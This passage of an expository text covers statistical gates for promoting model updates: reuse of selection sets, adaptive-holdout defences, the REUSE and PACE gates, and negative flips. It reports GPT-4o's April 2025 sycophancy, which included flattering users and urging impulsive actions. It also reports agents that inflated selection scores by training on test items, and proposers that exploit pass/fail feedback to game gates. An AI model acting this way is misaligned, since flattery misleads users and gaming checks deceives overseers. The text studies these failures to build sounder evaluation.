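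The exact test is often stricter than its nominal 5% because the number of wins must be a whole number. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, prefer a *mid-p* version, which counts only half the probability of the observed result. Four wins and no losses then give a p-value of 3.1% instead of 6.3%, so the child passes. But Chen and Li's proof needs an error rate of at most 5% for every possible number of discordant items, which the mid-p version does not guarantee.

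### Why selection does not add false promotions

Chen and Li's theorem shows that a child whose true gain is zero or negative has at most a 5% chance of passing the exact test, given that its parent was selected. The bound holds for any number of candidate parents, and fresh items can supplement the reused ones. Like the deflated Sharpe ratio, the bound does not give the chance that a promoted child is an improvement.

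To see why the theorem holds, consider one candidate parent and its worthless child, and suppose we know which items are discordant but not which model was right on each. The child then wins each discordant item independently, with probability at most one half. Each item the child wins is one the parent got wrong, which lowered the parent's score and its chance of selection. Learning that this parent had the highest score therefore cannot make a large number of wins more likely. The formal proof uses a standard inequality for independent variables, under which a quantity that can only rise with each win cannot be positively correlated with one that can only fall.

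The argument requires results to be independent across items but not across models, so it still holds when checkpoints trained from the same base model fail on the same items, as they often do. A correct answer gains the parent a point on each rival that got the item wrong and leaves its margin over the others unchanged, whereas a wrong answer either leaves a margin unchanged or reduces it by a point. A wrong answer therefore never helps the parent win selection, however similar its rivals' answers are to its own.

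The theorem also covers cases where reuse makes a harmful child look less harmful. For example, a parent might be selected only if the set includes at least one item of a kind that both it and its child answer correctly. The sets that lead to its selection then contain slightly fewer discordant items than average, so a harmful child's measured loss is smaller than its true loss. But the child's chance of winning each discordant item is no higher, so the test's error rate stays below 5%.

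### Conditions for the guarantee

The developer must finalize the update recipe, including the training data and random seeds, before seeing any results from the selection set. They can specify a recipe for each candidate parent in advance and train only the winner's child. Gathering training examples to correct the parent's mistakes on the selection set breaks this condition.

The parent must also have the most correct answers on the selection set, marked the same way as in the later test, with ties broken by a rule fixed in advance. Choosing the parent by validation loss is not covered. The items must be drawn independently from the population for which the developer wants to know the gain. Several questions from one customer would generally break independence. Kübler and colleagues recommend removing items on which the two models are unlikely to differ, because running them uses resources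 but adds no evidence. Removing them before a comparison that reuses the selection set would require a separate proof.

Chen and Li give an example in which the selection set helps to choose the child. Questions come in three equally common kinds. The parent answers only the first kind correctly, one child only the second, and another child only the third. All three models have a true accuracy of one third, so neither child is an improvement. On 19 items, a child chosen in advance passes the exact test 2.8% of the time. If the developer instead tests whichever child scored higher on those items, the rate nearly doubles to 5.3%, slightly above the 5% limit, with only two children to choose from. Selection inflates the chosen child's score but not the parent's, because there was only one possible parent.

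### Experiments with Qwen and Mistral models

Chen and Li tested the method on two tasks. The first was inflecting Finnish or Turkish words correctly, with 40 trials using Qwen3-8B and 24 using Mistral-7B. The second was Banking77, with 48 trials using Qwen3-8B. In each trial they trained three parents, picked the best on 256 items, and trained a child from it.

The researchers designed half of the updates to help, training them on data that covered the whole task. Another quarter trained on only one language or half of the banking categories, which tends to make a model forget the rest. The last quarter trained repeatedly on 64 examples, which leads to overfitting. The researchers fixed each rule's decisions before analysing the results on 2,048 separate test draws per trial. The reuse and fresh tests could each use up to 334 calls for word inflection and 256 for Banking77.

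| Rule | Word inflection, accuracy | Helpful / harmful designs promoted (of 32 each) | Banking77, accuracy | Helpful / harmful designs promoted (of 24 each) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 57.5% | 0 / 0 | 73.6% | 0 / 0 |
| Always update | 60.1% | 32 / 32 | 62.2% | 24 / 24 |
| Any lead, reused items | 62.8% | 32 / 4 | 79.5% | 24 / 0 |
| Exact test, reused items | 62.0% | 26 / 1 | 79.0% | 22 / 0 |
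| Exact test with adjusted cut-off, fresh items | 62.3% | 28 / 0 | 78.8% | 21 / 0 |

On word inflection, the exact test on reused items beat always updating by 1.92 points and never updating by 4.51 points. On Banking77, it beat them by 16.80 and 5.37 points. The 1.92-point gain is the least certain. After correction for multiple comparisons, it was significant in a one-sided test (p = 0.035) but not in a two-sided one (p = 0.071).

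The large gain on Banking77 depends on the mix of helpful and harmful updates. The harmful designs there lowered accuracy by about 35 points on average, which almost any test would detect. A team whose updates usually help would gain much less from the test, and might end up worse off by rejecting some helpful updates.

Promoting any child with a lead gave the highest accuracy on both tasks, because few of these updates had true gains near zero. That rule would promote a third to a half of the children that are no better than their parents. The experiments included few such children, so they hardly tested the exact test's main advantage.

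### Reused or fresh items

The results do not show that reuse is more accurate than a fresh test using the same resources, or that the two are equally accurate. For this comparison, Chen and Li set the fresh test's cut-off at 5.7%, after proving that its overall error rate would stay below 5%. Reuse was 0.22 points worse on word inflection (95% interval, −0.72 to 0.27) and 0.23 points better on Banking77 (−0.90 to 1.36).

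Whether reuse detects more improvements depends on how much of the child's gain the parent's luck hides. Let Δ be the child's true gain and δ the average amount by which reuse understates it. With 256 calls, the strength of the evidence is roughly proportional to (Δ − δ)·√256 with reused items and Δ·√128 with fresh ones, so reuse is better if δ is less than about 29% of Δ. If δ is 1.2 points, as on Banking77, the child's true gain must be more than about 4 points for reuse to be better. For smaller gains, fresh items would work better unless δ were also smaller, as it may be when a child closely resembles its parent.

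Individual trials on Banking77 show both effects. One child was 13.7 points better on the separate test items. It won 36 of the reused items and lost 15 (p = 0.2%), but the p-value on 128 fresh pairs was 7.6%, so the fresh test rejected it. Another child was 14.7 points better, but reuse understated its gain by 10.4 points. It won 37 of the reused items and lost 26, so the reuse test rejected it, while the fresh test promoted it.

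The helpful updates in these experiments raised accuracy by 10 to 12 points on average, so the fresh test already accepted most of them. In 112 earlier word-inflection trials, all the children did better than their parents on separate test items. Of these children, 99 were promoted when the data was reused and 86 when the test data was fresh. Average accuracy was 1.03 points higher with reuse (95% interval, 0.31 to 1.75). This evidence is weaker because Chen and Li pooled the trials afterwards and changed the fresh test for some of them after seeing the results. Always updating would also have done best in those trials.

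### Stopping when the result is certain

A test can stop early once the remaining answers cannot change its result. Chen and Li call a proof that a test has reached this point a *completion certificate*. After each answer, a program calculates the p-value for the best and worst possible outcomes on the remaining items. The program rejects the child if even the best outcome would fail, and promotes it if even the worst would pass. The decision is always the same as it would have been at the end, so these repeated checks do not add false promotions.

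The parent's stored answers make it easier to reject a child early. If the parent got 192 of 256 items right, the child can win at most the other 64. Once the child has lost 46 items, it cannot pass even by winning all 64, because the chance of at least 64 heads in 110 tosses is just over 5%.

On Banking77, the reuse test needed an average of 160 of its 256 calls, and the fresh test needed 208. The reuse test stopped after an average of 89 calls for children trained on half the categories and 73 for those trained repeatedly on 64 examples. Helpful updates needed about 239 calls, since a child must build a large lead before its promotion is certain. On word inflection, the reuse test saved only 45 of 334 calls. Chen and Li calculated these savings from complete sets of answers they had already collected, and did not measure time or money saved.

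### Repeated updates

The theorem covers only one update. If the developer promotes the child and then designs another update, the new recipe may depend on the result of the first test, and therefore on the selection set. The new incumbent was also chosen for passing that test rather than for having the highest score among candidates fixed in advance. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing about a second test on the same items, even if a lucky score on them still makes the incumbent harder to beat.

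Using fresh items for every test restores the 5% limit for each decision, but not for the series as a whole. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proves a guarantee for a series of adaptive updates tested on one fixed set. The guarantee assumes that the process proposing the updates receives no information from that set except which updates were promoted.

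## Gates that tell the proposer only pass or fail

In adaptive reuse, the proposer (the person or program that designs the challengers) learns about the selection set from the scores the gate reveals. If the gate reports only pass or fail for each challenger, the proposer learns so little that a statistician can count everything it might have learned and correct for all of it.

### Why counting the tests is not enough

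A Bonferroni correction for the number of tests works if each worthless challenger has only a small chance of passing, which is true when its design does not depend on the test items. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack that violates this condition in a machine-learning competition, where participants submit predicted labels and see their scores on a hidden test set. The attacker submits many sets of random yes-or-no labels, discards those that score below 50%, and takes a majority vote of the rest on each item. The remaining sets agree with the hidden labels slightly more often than not, and the vote combines these small advantages.

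With 400 random submissions and 4,000 hidden labels, the vote scores about 57%, nine standard errors above its true accuracy of 50%. A Bonferroni correction for all 401 submissions would require a score of only 52.9%. The correction is adequate for the 400 random submissions but not for the vote, which depends on their scores and therefore on the hidden labels.

An honest analyst can make the same mistake by checking variables on held-out data, which looks like good practice. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a simulation with 10,000 variables and labels assigned by coin flip. The simulated analyst kept variables that correlated with the label in the same direction on the training data and on 10,000 held-out cases, then combined 500 of them into a classifier. It scored over 63% on the held-out cases, although no classifier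 could have a true accuracy above 50%. The score was inflated because the analyst had already used those cases to choose the variables, so they were no longer an independent test.

### The reusable holdout and the Ladder

Dwork and colleagues proposed a program, called a *reusable holdout*, that controls the analyst's access to the held-out data. When the analyst submits a model, the program compares its scores on the training and held-out data. If they agree within a margin (4 points in the experiment), the program returns the training score, so the analyst learns only that the two were close. If they differ by more, it returns the held-out score with random noise added and deducts one from a limited budget of such answers. With this program, the analyst in the simulation no longer overfitted to the held-out cases. In theory, the number of models the program can check grows exponentially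 with the number of held-out items, provided that only a limited number of the models overfit.

Blum and Hardt's *Ladder* reveals a new score only if it beats the participant's previous best by a margin, and otherwise repeats the old best. Random submissions soon stop setting records, because each record makes the next one harder, so the attacker has few successful submissions to combine. The error in the leading score grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions, whereas the attack on an ordinary leaderboard inflates that error in proportion to the square root of the number.

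Blum and Hardt also replayed 1,785 submissions to a photo-rating contest on Kaggle, a competition website. The Ladder produced nearly the same ranking as Kaggle's own leaderboard. It did no harm, but the contest had shown little overfitting, so they could not use it to show a benefit.

The Ladder's protection weakens when one participant controls several accounts. The guarantee in *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) requires the number of test items to grow in proportion to the number of accounts. A company that runs ten agents against one selection set and lets them share their results has the same problem.

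Nakkiran and Błasiok (2018), in *The Generic Holdout*, removed the scores altogether. In their method, scientists explore one part of their data freely and test hypotheses on another, where they learn only whether each hypothesis passed. They can measure the size of a confirmed effect on a third, separate set.

### Counting the possible histories

A proposer that has received only "fail" results could have written the same challengers in advance by assuming that each one would fail. Even after a thousand rejections, the challengers therefore amount to a list fixed beforehand, and an ordinary correction for a thousand tests is valid. The first pass changes this, because it could come in any round and the proposer may react differently depending on the round.

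Once the proposer's random seeds and development data are fixed, its next challenger depends only on the history of decisions, so the number of possible challengers is still finite. In principle, someone could list every possible history and the challenger it leads to without looking at the selection set. The challenger that actually appears is always on that list. If the list has N entries, and each entry's score has at most a probability q of being wrong by more than ε, the probability that any of them is wrong by more than ε is at most N·q. This is Bonferroni's argument again, applied to the challengers that *could* have appeared instead of the tests that took place.

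For scores between 0 and 1, averaged over n independent items, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives q = 2·exp(−2nε²). Setting N·q equal to the permitted error probability δ gives

ε = √(ln(2N/δ) / (2n)).

*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) applies this to a gate that returns one bit per query, indicating whether the new model beat the best so far. The first model always counts as an improvement. With T queries, the other j − 1 improvements can fall among the remaining T − 1 queries, so the number of histories that lead to the j-th improvement is the binomial coefficient C(T − 1, j − 1). Bertran and colleagues allowed 50 queries and seven improvements on 5,000 items. They divided a 5% error probability equally among the seven improvements, so δ is about 0.7% for each.

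| Improvement | Possible histories | Largest error in its score |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 2.4 points |
| 2nd | 49 | 3.1 points |
| 4th | 18,424 | 3.9 points |
| 7th | about 14 million | 4.7 points |

Fourteen million histories only double the error bound, because N appears inside a logarithm. If the gate revealed exact scores, each of the first 49 queries would have 5,001 possible answers, and the same formula would give a bound of about 21 points. Failed queries add comparatively little to the bound. With 500 queries instead of 50, and still seven improvements, the bound on the last improvement rises only from 4.7 to 6.0 points.

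The guarantee requires the operator to set both limits in advance, and it assumes the worst case. For an image classifier with 94% accuracy, a sharper inequality narrows the range from 4.7 points either way to 2.5 below the measured score and 2.0 above it. On the five classification tasks that Bertran and colleagues tried, the selection and held-out scores differed by at most 1.9 points. But even a 2-point bound on each model's score is too wide to confirm that one model is one point better than another, so a gate needs a paired test to confirm a difference that small.

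### Research agents with one bit of feedback

Withholding scores could slow the search for better models. Bertran and colleagues tested this with Claude Opus agents that wrote and revised training programs for eight tasks, including predicting incomes from census data, classifying images and modelling text. On held-out data for all eight tasks, agents that received one bit per query matched or slightly outperformed agents that saw full scores. Each kind of agent had only three runs per task, so the slight advantages may be luck. Bertran and colleagues suggest that one bit was enough because the agents mostly chose between approaches with large differences. The selection sets also held at least 5,000 items, whereas with 16 items the bit would often be wrong.

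They also tested how much information a successful strategy contains. After an agent with access to full scores had set a series of records, a second agent summarised the strategy behind each record in at most 32 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A third agent received this summary and the training data, but not the selection set or the first agent's code, and built its own model. In 38 of 41 cases, its score was no more than 5% worse than the original. Without a summary, the third agent only matched the first agent's first attempt, so the improvement came from the summaries. One language-model strategy with about 30 unusual settings still worked when summarised in 16 tokens, but not in 8.

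A summary that short can hold little about the peculiarities of particular test items, so Bertran and colleagues read the result as evidence that the gains were real. The counting argument gives this reading only weak formal support. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are so many possible 32-token summaries that the error bound on 5,000 items is almost 20 points. The bound also applies only to the third agent's model, not to the original one.

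Gains that depend on the selection set should disappear under compression. To check this, Bertran and colleagues gave agents the selection items and told them to maximise the score by any means. At 38 of 102 records, the model scored more than 10% better on the selection set than on held-out data, often because the agent had trained on the selection items. Even 128-token summaries reproduced none of these 38 results, and they failed to reproduce 6 of the other 64. Compression therefore catches blatant cheating, but it would probably miss the one or two points of inflation that honest selection produces, because a 5% tolerance on a score of 94% is 4.7 points.

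### Why heavily reused benchmarks have held up

The theory of adaptive reuse predicts more damage than researchers have found in practice. Bertran and colleagues cite two influential 2019 studies. Recht and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image benchmarks that researchers had reused for years. Models were less accurate on the new sets, but those that did better on the old sets mostly did better on the new ones too. Roelofs and colleagues compared public and final rankings in over a hundred Kaggle competitions and found little sign of substantial overfitting.

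Researchers have offered several explanations. Competing models tend to make similar predictions, so a thousand submissions give far fewer than a thousand independent chances of a lucky score. When there are many possible labels, as on ImageNet, a score reveals less about the right answers. Successful strategies may also be short combinations of familiar choices, as the compression experiment suggests. Blum and Hardt add that people are in effect running the Ladder themselves if they use a test set only to check whether their latest model clearly beats their previous best.

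These findings are reassuring for large test sets. The standard evaluation sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet have 10,000 and 50,000 images, whereas Hu and Tang's instruction-writing loops reused 16 items and ended with scores 13 to 20 points too high. The studies also compare many models at once, and a benchmark can rank models well overall even if many of the small steps between them are false promotions. Bertran and colleagues also cite a 2025 reanalysis of automatic tuning by Schneider and colleagues, in which overfitting to the validation data was usually mild but sometimes led to settings worse than the defaults.

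### An error budget for every history

REUSE, the gate that Sun and colleagues propose, applies the counting argument to gains. Like alpha-investing, it spends a total error probability, such as 5%, across many tests. In round t, after p promotions and with K challengers to test, each comparison receives the share

δ = α / [t(t + 1) · (p + 1)(p + 2) · C(t − 1, p) · K^(p+1)].

The binomial coefficient counts the possible sets of rounds in which the p promotions happened. Each promotion could have gone to any of K challengers, and K more are now up for testing, which gives K^(p+1). The other two factors make the shares add up to at most α, however long the run lasts. REUSE uses half of each share for an exact McNemar test of whether the challenger is better, and the other half for a lower bound on its gain. With probability at least 1 − α, every promotion in the run is a real improvement.

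The table shows how strict this becomes with α = 5% and one challenger per round. The last column assumes 2,000 items, 10% of them discordant.

| Round | Earlier promotions | Level of the test | Lead required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.6% | about 1.8 points |
| 4 | 2 | 0.0035% | about 2.8 points |
| 20 | 3 | 0.0000003% | about 4.1 points |
| 100 | 5 | less than one in a trillion | about 5.6 points |

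Some increase of this kind is unavoidable, because promotions reveal information even when the gate hides every score. Sun and colleagues construct a proposer that exploits this by combining a small real improvement with an arbitrary change that has no effect on average. It sizes the improvement so that the combination passes only if the arbitrary change happens to suit the selection items. Each pass therefore identifies a lucky change. After enough passes, the proposer combines the lucky changes into one challenger, with no further real improvement. Their chance gains on the selection items add up, and the challenger passes unless the threshold has risen with the number of promotions. The proof covers a broad class of threshold rules but uses graded scores, so it does not directly apply to every gate that marks answers right or wrong.

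### The forest-cover experiment

Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on Covertype, a data set for predicting the type of forest on a plot of land. In each of 200 rounds, a small language model proposed up to eight changes to the settings of a conventional classifier. The researchers ran every gate 30 times and judged each promotion on 50,000 held-out cases.

| Gate | False / all promotions, 2,000 items | True gain | False / all promotions, 10,000 items | True gain |
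|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promote the best of eight if it leads | 75 / 390 | 7.04 points | 71 / 426 | 7.19 points |
| Test every challenger at the 5% level | 4 / 193 | 6.45 points | 3 / 243 | 7.23 points |
| Bonferroni, 5% divided by 1,600 tests | 0 / 38 | 2.35 points | 0 / 194 | 6.90 points |
| REUSE | 0 / 97 | 7.02 points | 0 / 177 | 7.19 points |

REUSE avoided false promotions without losing any of the average gain, while the Bonferroni gate missed most of the available improvement when it had only 2,000 items. But the gates did not all receive the same challengers. REUSE first screened changes on a separate development set of 20,000 cases and submitted only those that looked clearly better there. In a later set of ten runs with 2,000 items, it used the selection set only about four times per run, so it stayed in the first few rows of its error budget, where the tests are least strict.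 The improvements it submitted were also larger.

A variant of REUSE that edited the incumbent directly and consulted the selection set in every round also made no false promotions. It averaged 1.0 promotion per run with 2,000 items and 3.3 with 10,000, while Bonferroni averaged 1.3 and 6.5. So REUSE's advantage over Bonferroni seems to come mainly from screening and from consulting the selection set rarely, and less from the way it counts histories. Four REUSE runs with 2,000 items gained more than 9 points, while no run of any other gate exceeded 7.44, probably because screening let the search reach settings that were never tried under the other gates. Without those four runs, REUSE's average gain would be about 6.5 points.

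Sun and colleagues measured the effect of the test itself in a separate experiment. They shrank the development set to 500 cases and lowered the screening standard so that more bad challengers would pass screening. With 10,000 selection items, REUSE promoted 47 real improvements and rejected all nine challengers that were no better than the incumbent. The same procedure without the test made six false promotions in ten runs.

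REUSE also adds up its lower bounds to certify a minimum total gain. With 2,000 items, the certified total averaged only 0.9 points, although the true gain was 7.0, because each promotion's lower bound subtracts its own margin for error. Comparing the final model directly with the first subtracts only one margin, and this certified 3.1 points. With 10,000 items, adding the bounds certified 2.7 points and the direct comparison certified 5.3.

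### When false promotions are cheap

Promoting the best of eight led to 75 false promotions and still produced the same average gain as REUSE. In this experiment, missing improvements hurt accuracy far more than accepting bad changes. The worst promotion with 2,000 items lowered accuracy by 0.89 points, and the runs averaged 2.5 false promotions out of 13. Real improvements were plentiful, and a later change could undo an earlier mistake. Most of these runs also ended close to the same accuracy, perhaps because they had exhausted the gains available from the permitted settings, in which case a few false promotions along the way would hardly affect the final result.

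A loop with few real improvements left has little to offset harmful promotions. Most of Hu and Tang's later rewrites were harmful, and if a gate tests many slightly worse challengers on fresh items, accuracy can drift downwards for as long as the loop runs. The experiment also didn't account for the disruption of promotion itself. Replacing a hospital's diagnostic software takes work and may confuse its users even if accuracy stays the same. The experiment measured only accuracy, so a promotion that counted as harmless could have made the model worse in other ways.

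### PACE

ZayxShawn's gate, PACE, tests each challenger by betting on it, starting with one unit of imaginary money. At each discordant selection item, the gate bets half its money that the challenger is the one that got it right. A win multiplies the money by 1.5 and a loss halves it. The gate promotes the challenger as soon as the money reaches 20 units, and rejects it if the items run out first. Eight wins in a row are enough for promotion, while a challenger with one loss needs ten wins in total.

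If the challenger is no better than the incumbent, every bet is fair or unfavourable, so the money cannot grow on average. A gate that starts with one unit then has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 units. This limit holds however often the gate checks its balance, so it can stop at any time. The sequential probability ratio test is based on the same reasoning.

ZayxShawn tested PACE on small language models that revised their own instructions, using 40 items for selection. In one experiment, the starting instruction contained a harmful line, and removing it raised accuracy by more than 50 points. PACE promoted only that change, while 30 to 42% of the promotions under keep-if-better brought no improvement. PACE also used about 18% fewer evaluations because it stopped early. When no large improvement was available, keep-if-better made 13 to 21 promotions per run, while PACE averaged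 fewer than one.

These tests are weak evidence of how PACE would treat ordinary improvements. If the gate uses each of the 40 items once, the smallest measured gain that can pass is 20 points, from eight wins without a loss. More items would help only up to a point, because with bets of half the money, the balance tends to shrink unless the challenger wins more than 63% of the discordant items. If 10% of items are discordant, that threshold corresponds to a true gain of 2.6 points. With smaller bets, the gate can detect smaller gains but takes longer.

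The 5% limit applies to each decision separately, so a proposer that submits 200 worthless challengers could get ten of them promoted on average without violating the guarantee. The limit also assumes the challenger's design does not depend on the items in the test. When a loop reuses the same 40 items, earlier decisions influence later challengers, and the bets may no longer be fair. ZayxShawn states both restrictions and treats the effect of reuse as a question for experiments.

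An operator could extend the guarantee to a whole run by combining the bets with the REUSE error budget. In the fourth round, after two promotions, the gate would have to reach 14,400 units instead of 20, which takes 24 straight wins instead of eight. It would also have to hide how many items it had used, because the proposer could infer from an early stop that the challenger had a large lead.

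## The GPT-4o update that passed its tests in April 2025

The corrections in the earlier sections address errors in a score, but they don't help when the score leaves out something important. OpenAI had this problem in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT to a version that had done well in its tests and in comparisons by users. It withdrew the update within days because the model was *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered people and agreed with them too readily.

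### What the update changed

OpenAI explained the failure in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* on 29 April and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* on 2 May 2025. According to the second, OpenAI tests many small training changes separately, combines them into one model and evaluates that model for release. Part of the training is reinforcement learning, which makes the model more likely to write responses that several reward signals rate highly.

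The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Stockfish's developers ran a similar risk when they combined patches they had tested only separately.

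### The evidence before release

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, describes how OpenAI chose the update. Engineers created many candidates and kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety tests. They then A/B tested these on some users, and a version called HH stood out.

| Check | What it covered | Result for the update |
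|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality, general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus high-stakes questions | Among the best candidates |
| A/B tests | Ratings, side-by-side preferences, usage | Users preferred it and returned more often |
| Expert testers | How the model felt in conversation | Some said it "felt" slightly off |

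The two sources differ on how clear the testers' warning was. OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, though some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and set up a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy. Either way, OpenAI had a warning before release and gave more weight to users' positive response.

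The release process included no test for sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour already discouraged it. The trait could be measured, since OpenAI's rival Anthropic had developed an evaluation for it in 2022.

### Release and withdrawal

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained that ChatGPT called them geniuses, and it told one user that a "soggy cereal cafe" had potential as a business. OpenAI also lists more serious effects, such as validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. By Sunday the company had seen that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's system prompt to reduce the problem. On Monday 28 April it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

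The rollback restored GG, a version from late March that was also sycophantic, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. The company did not go back further because it would have lost GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. A sycophancy test that compared HH only with GG would have missed any increase in sycophancy that came with GG.

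OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process. It also said that behaviour problems, such as deception or personality issues, could block a launch based on testers' impressions or indirect measurements, even when A/B tests looked good. It planned an optional early-access phase for some updates and more detailed release notes.

A critical commentary, *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, objects that OpenAI did not specifically commit to never overruling its testers again. It argues that a company should at least find out why testers are uneasy before it launches. OpenAI came close to such a commitment when it promised to block launches on qualitative evidence, but it did not specify how strong the evidence must be.

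### Why more test items would not have helped

The update failed because users' approval was a poor guide to whether the model was good for them. The winner's curse may also have exaggerated HH's lead, as it does in other launches chosen by A/B test. A much larger A/B test would have measured users' approval more precisely and probably made the case for release look stronger. Fresh test items or an error budget would not have helped either, because sycophancy was not among the measures that decided the release.

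A longer test might have helped. In its first post, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Usage metrics can also mislead. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes. Heavy use may not have caused those outcomes, but a gate that favors models people return to daily would count these users as successes.

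### How an unmeasured trait can drift

Selection on approval can also change sycophancy over many updates. Suppose a team always promotes the best-rated of K candidates, and ratings and sycophancy correlate at ρ across candidates. If both are normally distributed, the winner is on average ρ·κ standard deviations more sycophantic than the average candidate, where κ is again the expected maximum of K standard normal draws. With ten candidates and a weak correlation of 0.2, that is 0.31 standard deviations.

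If the candidates' rates of sycophantic answers have a standard deviation of 2 points, each update adds about 0.6 points. Ten updates add about 6 points if each new group of candidates is, on average, as sycophantic as the version it would replace. Even if the team measured sycophancy, a comparison with a standard error of 1.6 points, as in the 400-item example, would usually miss the change from a single update, though it would probably detect the difference between the first version and the last.

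Training on ratings can have the same effect. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised form of training that scales each response's probability in proportion to exp(βr), where r is the response's reward and β is the strength of the optimisation. This multiplies the odds that the model agrees with a user's false belief by the average of exp(βr) over agreeing responses, divided by its average over responses that correct the user. If that ratio is 1.2 at every update, a sycophancy rate of 5% rises to only 5.9% after one update but to about 25% after ten.

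The ratio can be below one, in which case training reduces sycophancy. To see which case was more common, Shapira and colleagues used public reward models to score responses to questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's answer. Each question had 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring of several responses made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the rest. Whether training increases sycophancy overall therefore depends on what users ask and how raters judge the answers.

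The GPT-4o incident does not demonstrate a gradual trend of this kind. It was one update with several simultaneous changes, and the complaints about GG extend the evidence to only two versions. Because OpenAI had not measured sycophancy in its release process, there is no series of scores that could show a trend. Sycophancy can also decrease, as it did in August 2025 when OpenAI released the less validating GPT-5.

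### Negative flips

Even when a gate measures the right thing, an average can hide losses. A *negative flip* is a case that the incumbent handled correctly and the challenger gets wrong. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) defines the negative flip rate as the share of the incumbent's correct answers that become negative flips. Other researchers divide by all items, which gives a lower rate.

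Suppose an incumbent answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly. The challenger fixes 60 of the incumbent's 200 errors but gets 40 of the other 800 questions wrong, so it scores 820. Its score is 2 points higher even though it makes new errors on 4% of all questions, or 5% of those the incumbent had right. With 60 wins and 40 losses, the challenger passes McNemar's exact test (p = 2.8%). Promoting it is sound on average, but a customer whose work resembles those 40 questions gets a worse product. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* that for this reason forgetting one fact does not "average out" when a model recalls another.

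### Flip rates in recent updates

In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) asked three OpenAI models 900 questions, 50 times each. They counted a question as reliably better or worse if its success rate changed by at least 20 percentage points and the change was statistically significant.

| Update | Benchmark | Change in average score | Questions reliably better | Questions reliably worse |
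|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Graduate-level knowledge | +2.3 points | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Olympiad mathematics | +7.3 points | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Following instructions | +1.9 points | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Graduate-level knowledge | +1.4 points | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Olympiad mathematics | −4.1 points | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Following instructions | −3.9 points | 6.7% | 13.3% |

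Noise is an unlikely explanation, because Xu and Wu found no reliable changes when they repeated the procedure with shuffled version labels. But they had chosen benchmarks on which the models often gave inconsistent answers, so flips are probably rarer on ordinary tests. The last loss in the table shrank from 3.9 points to 0.04 when the scoring ignored small formatting differences, though it could still matter to a customer whose software needs the exact format.

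Sheng and Lu studied five updates of small open-weight models in detail. In every update, and on all six benchmarks, they found negative flips, which are questions that the old model answered correctly and the new one got wrong. When Qwen3 replaced Qwen2.5, accuracy on GSM8K rose by 3.1 points, but Qwen3 missed 31 of the 1,196 questions that Qwen2.5 had answered correctly (2.6%). On MMLU-Pro, accuracy rose by 2.1 points, but Qwen3 missed 365 of the 1,245 questions that Qwen2.5 had answered correctly (29%).

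Some of those 365 answers were probably lucky guesses. Harmon and colleagues estimate the number of such flips by assuming that a model guesses at random when it does not know the answer. New errors occurred on 12.2% of all items. By their formula, guessing accounts for about 3.7 percentage points of that for ten-option questions at these accuracies.

Random variation in the answers also affects the count. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, asked Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 each question ten times and compared the results with single answers. The single answers missed 42% of the reliable changes, and 25% of the changes they showed were not reliable. Llama 3.1's average accuracy was 1.6 points higher. It did reliably better on 11.0% of questions and reliably worse on 10.3%, improving in economics, law and psychology but getting worse in physics.

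Flips also matter when a language model grades the answers in a gate. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) used successive models to judge the relevance of search results. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite agreed with human judges more often than version 3.1 did, but it got wrong 5.7% of the judgements that the older version had got right. A team that updates its grader between rounds should therefore regrade the incumbent's answers.

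### Forgetting during training

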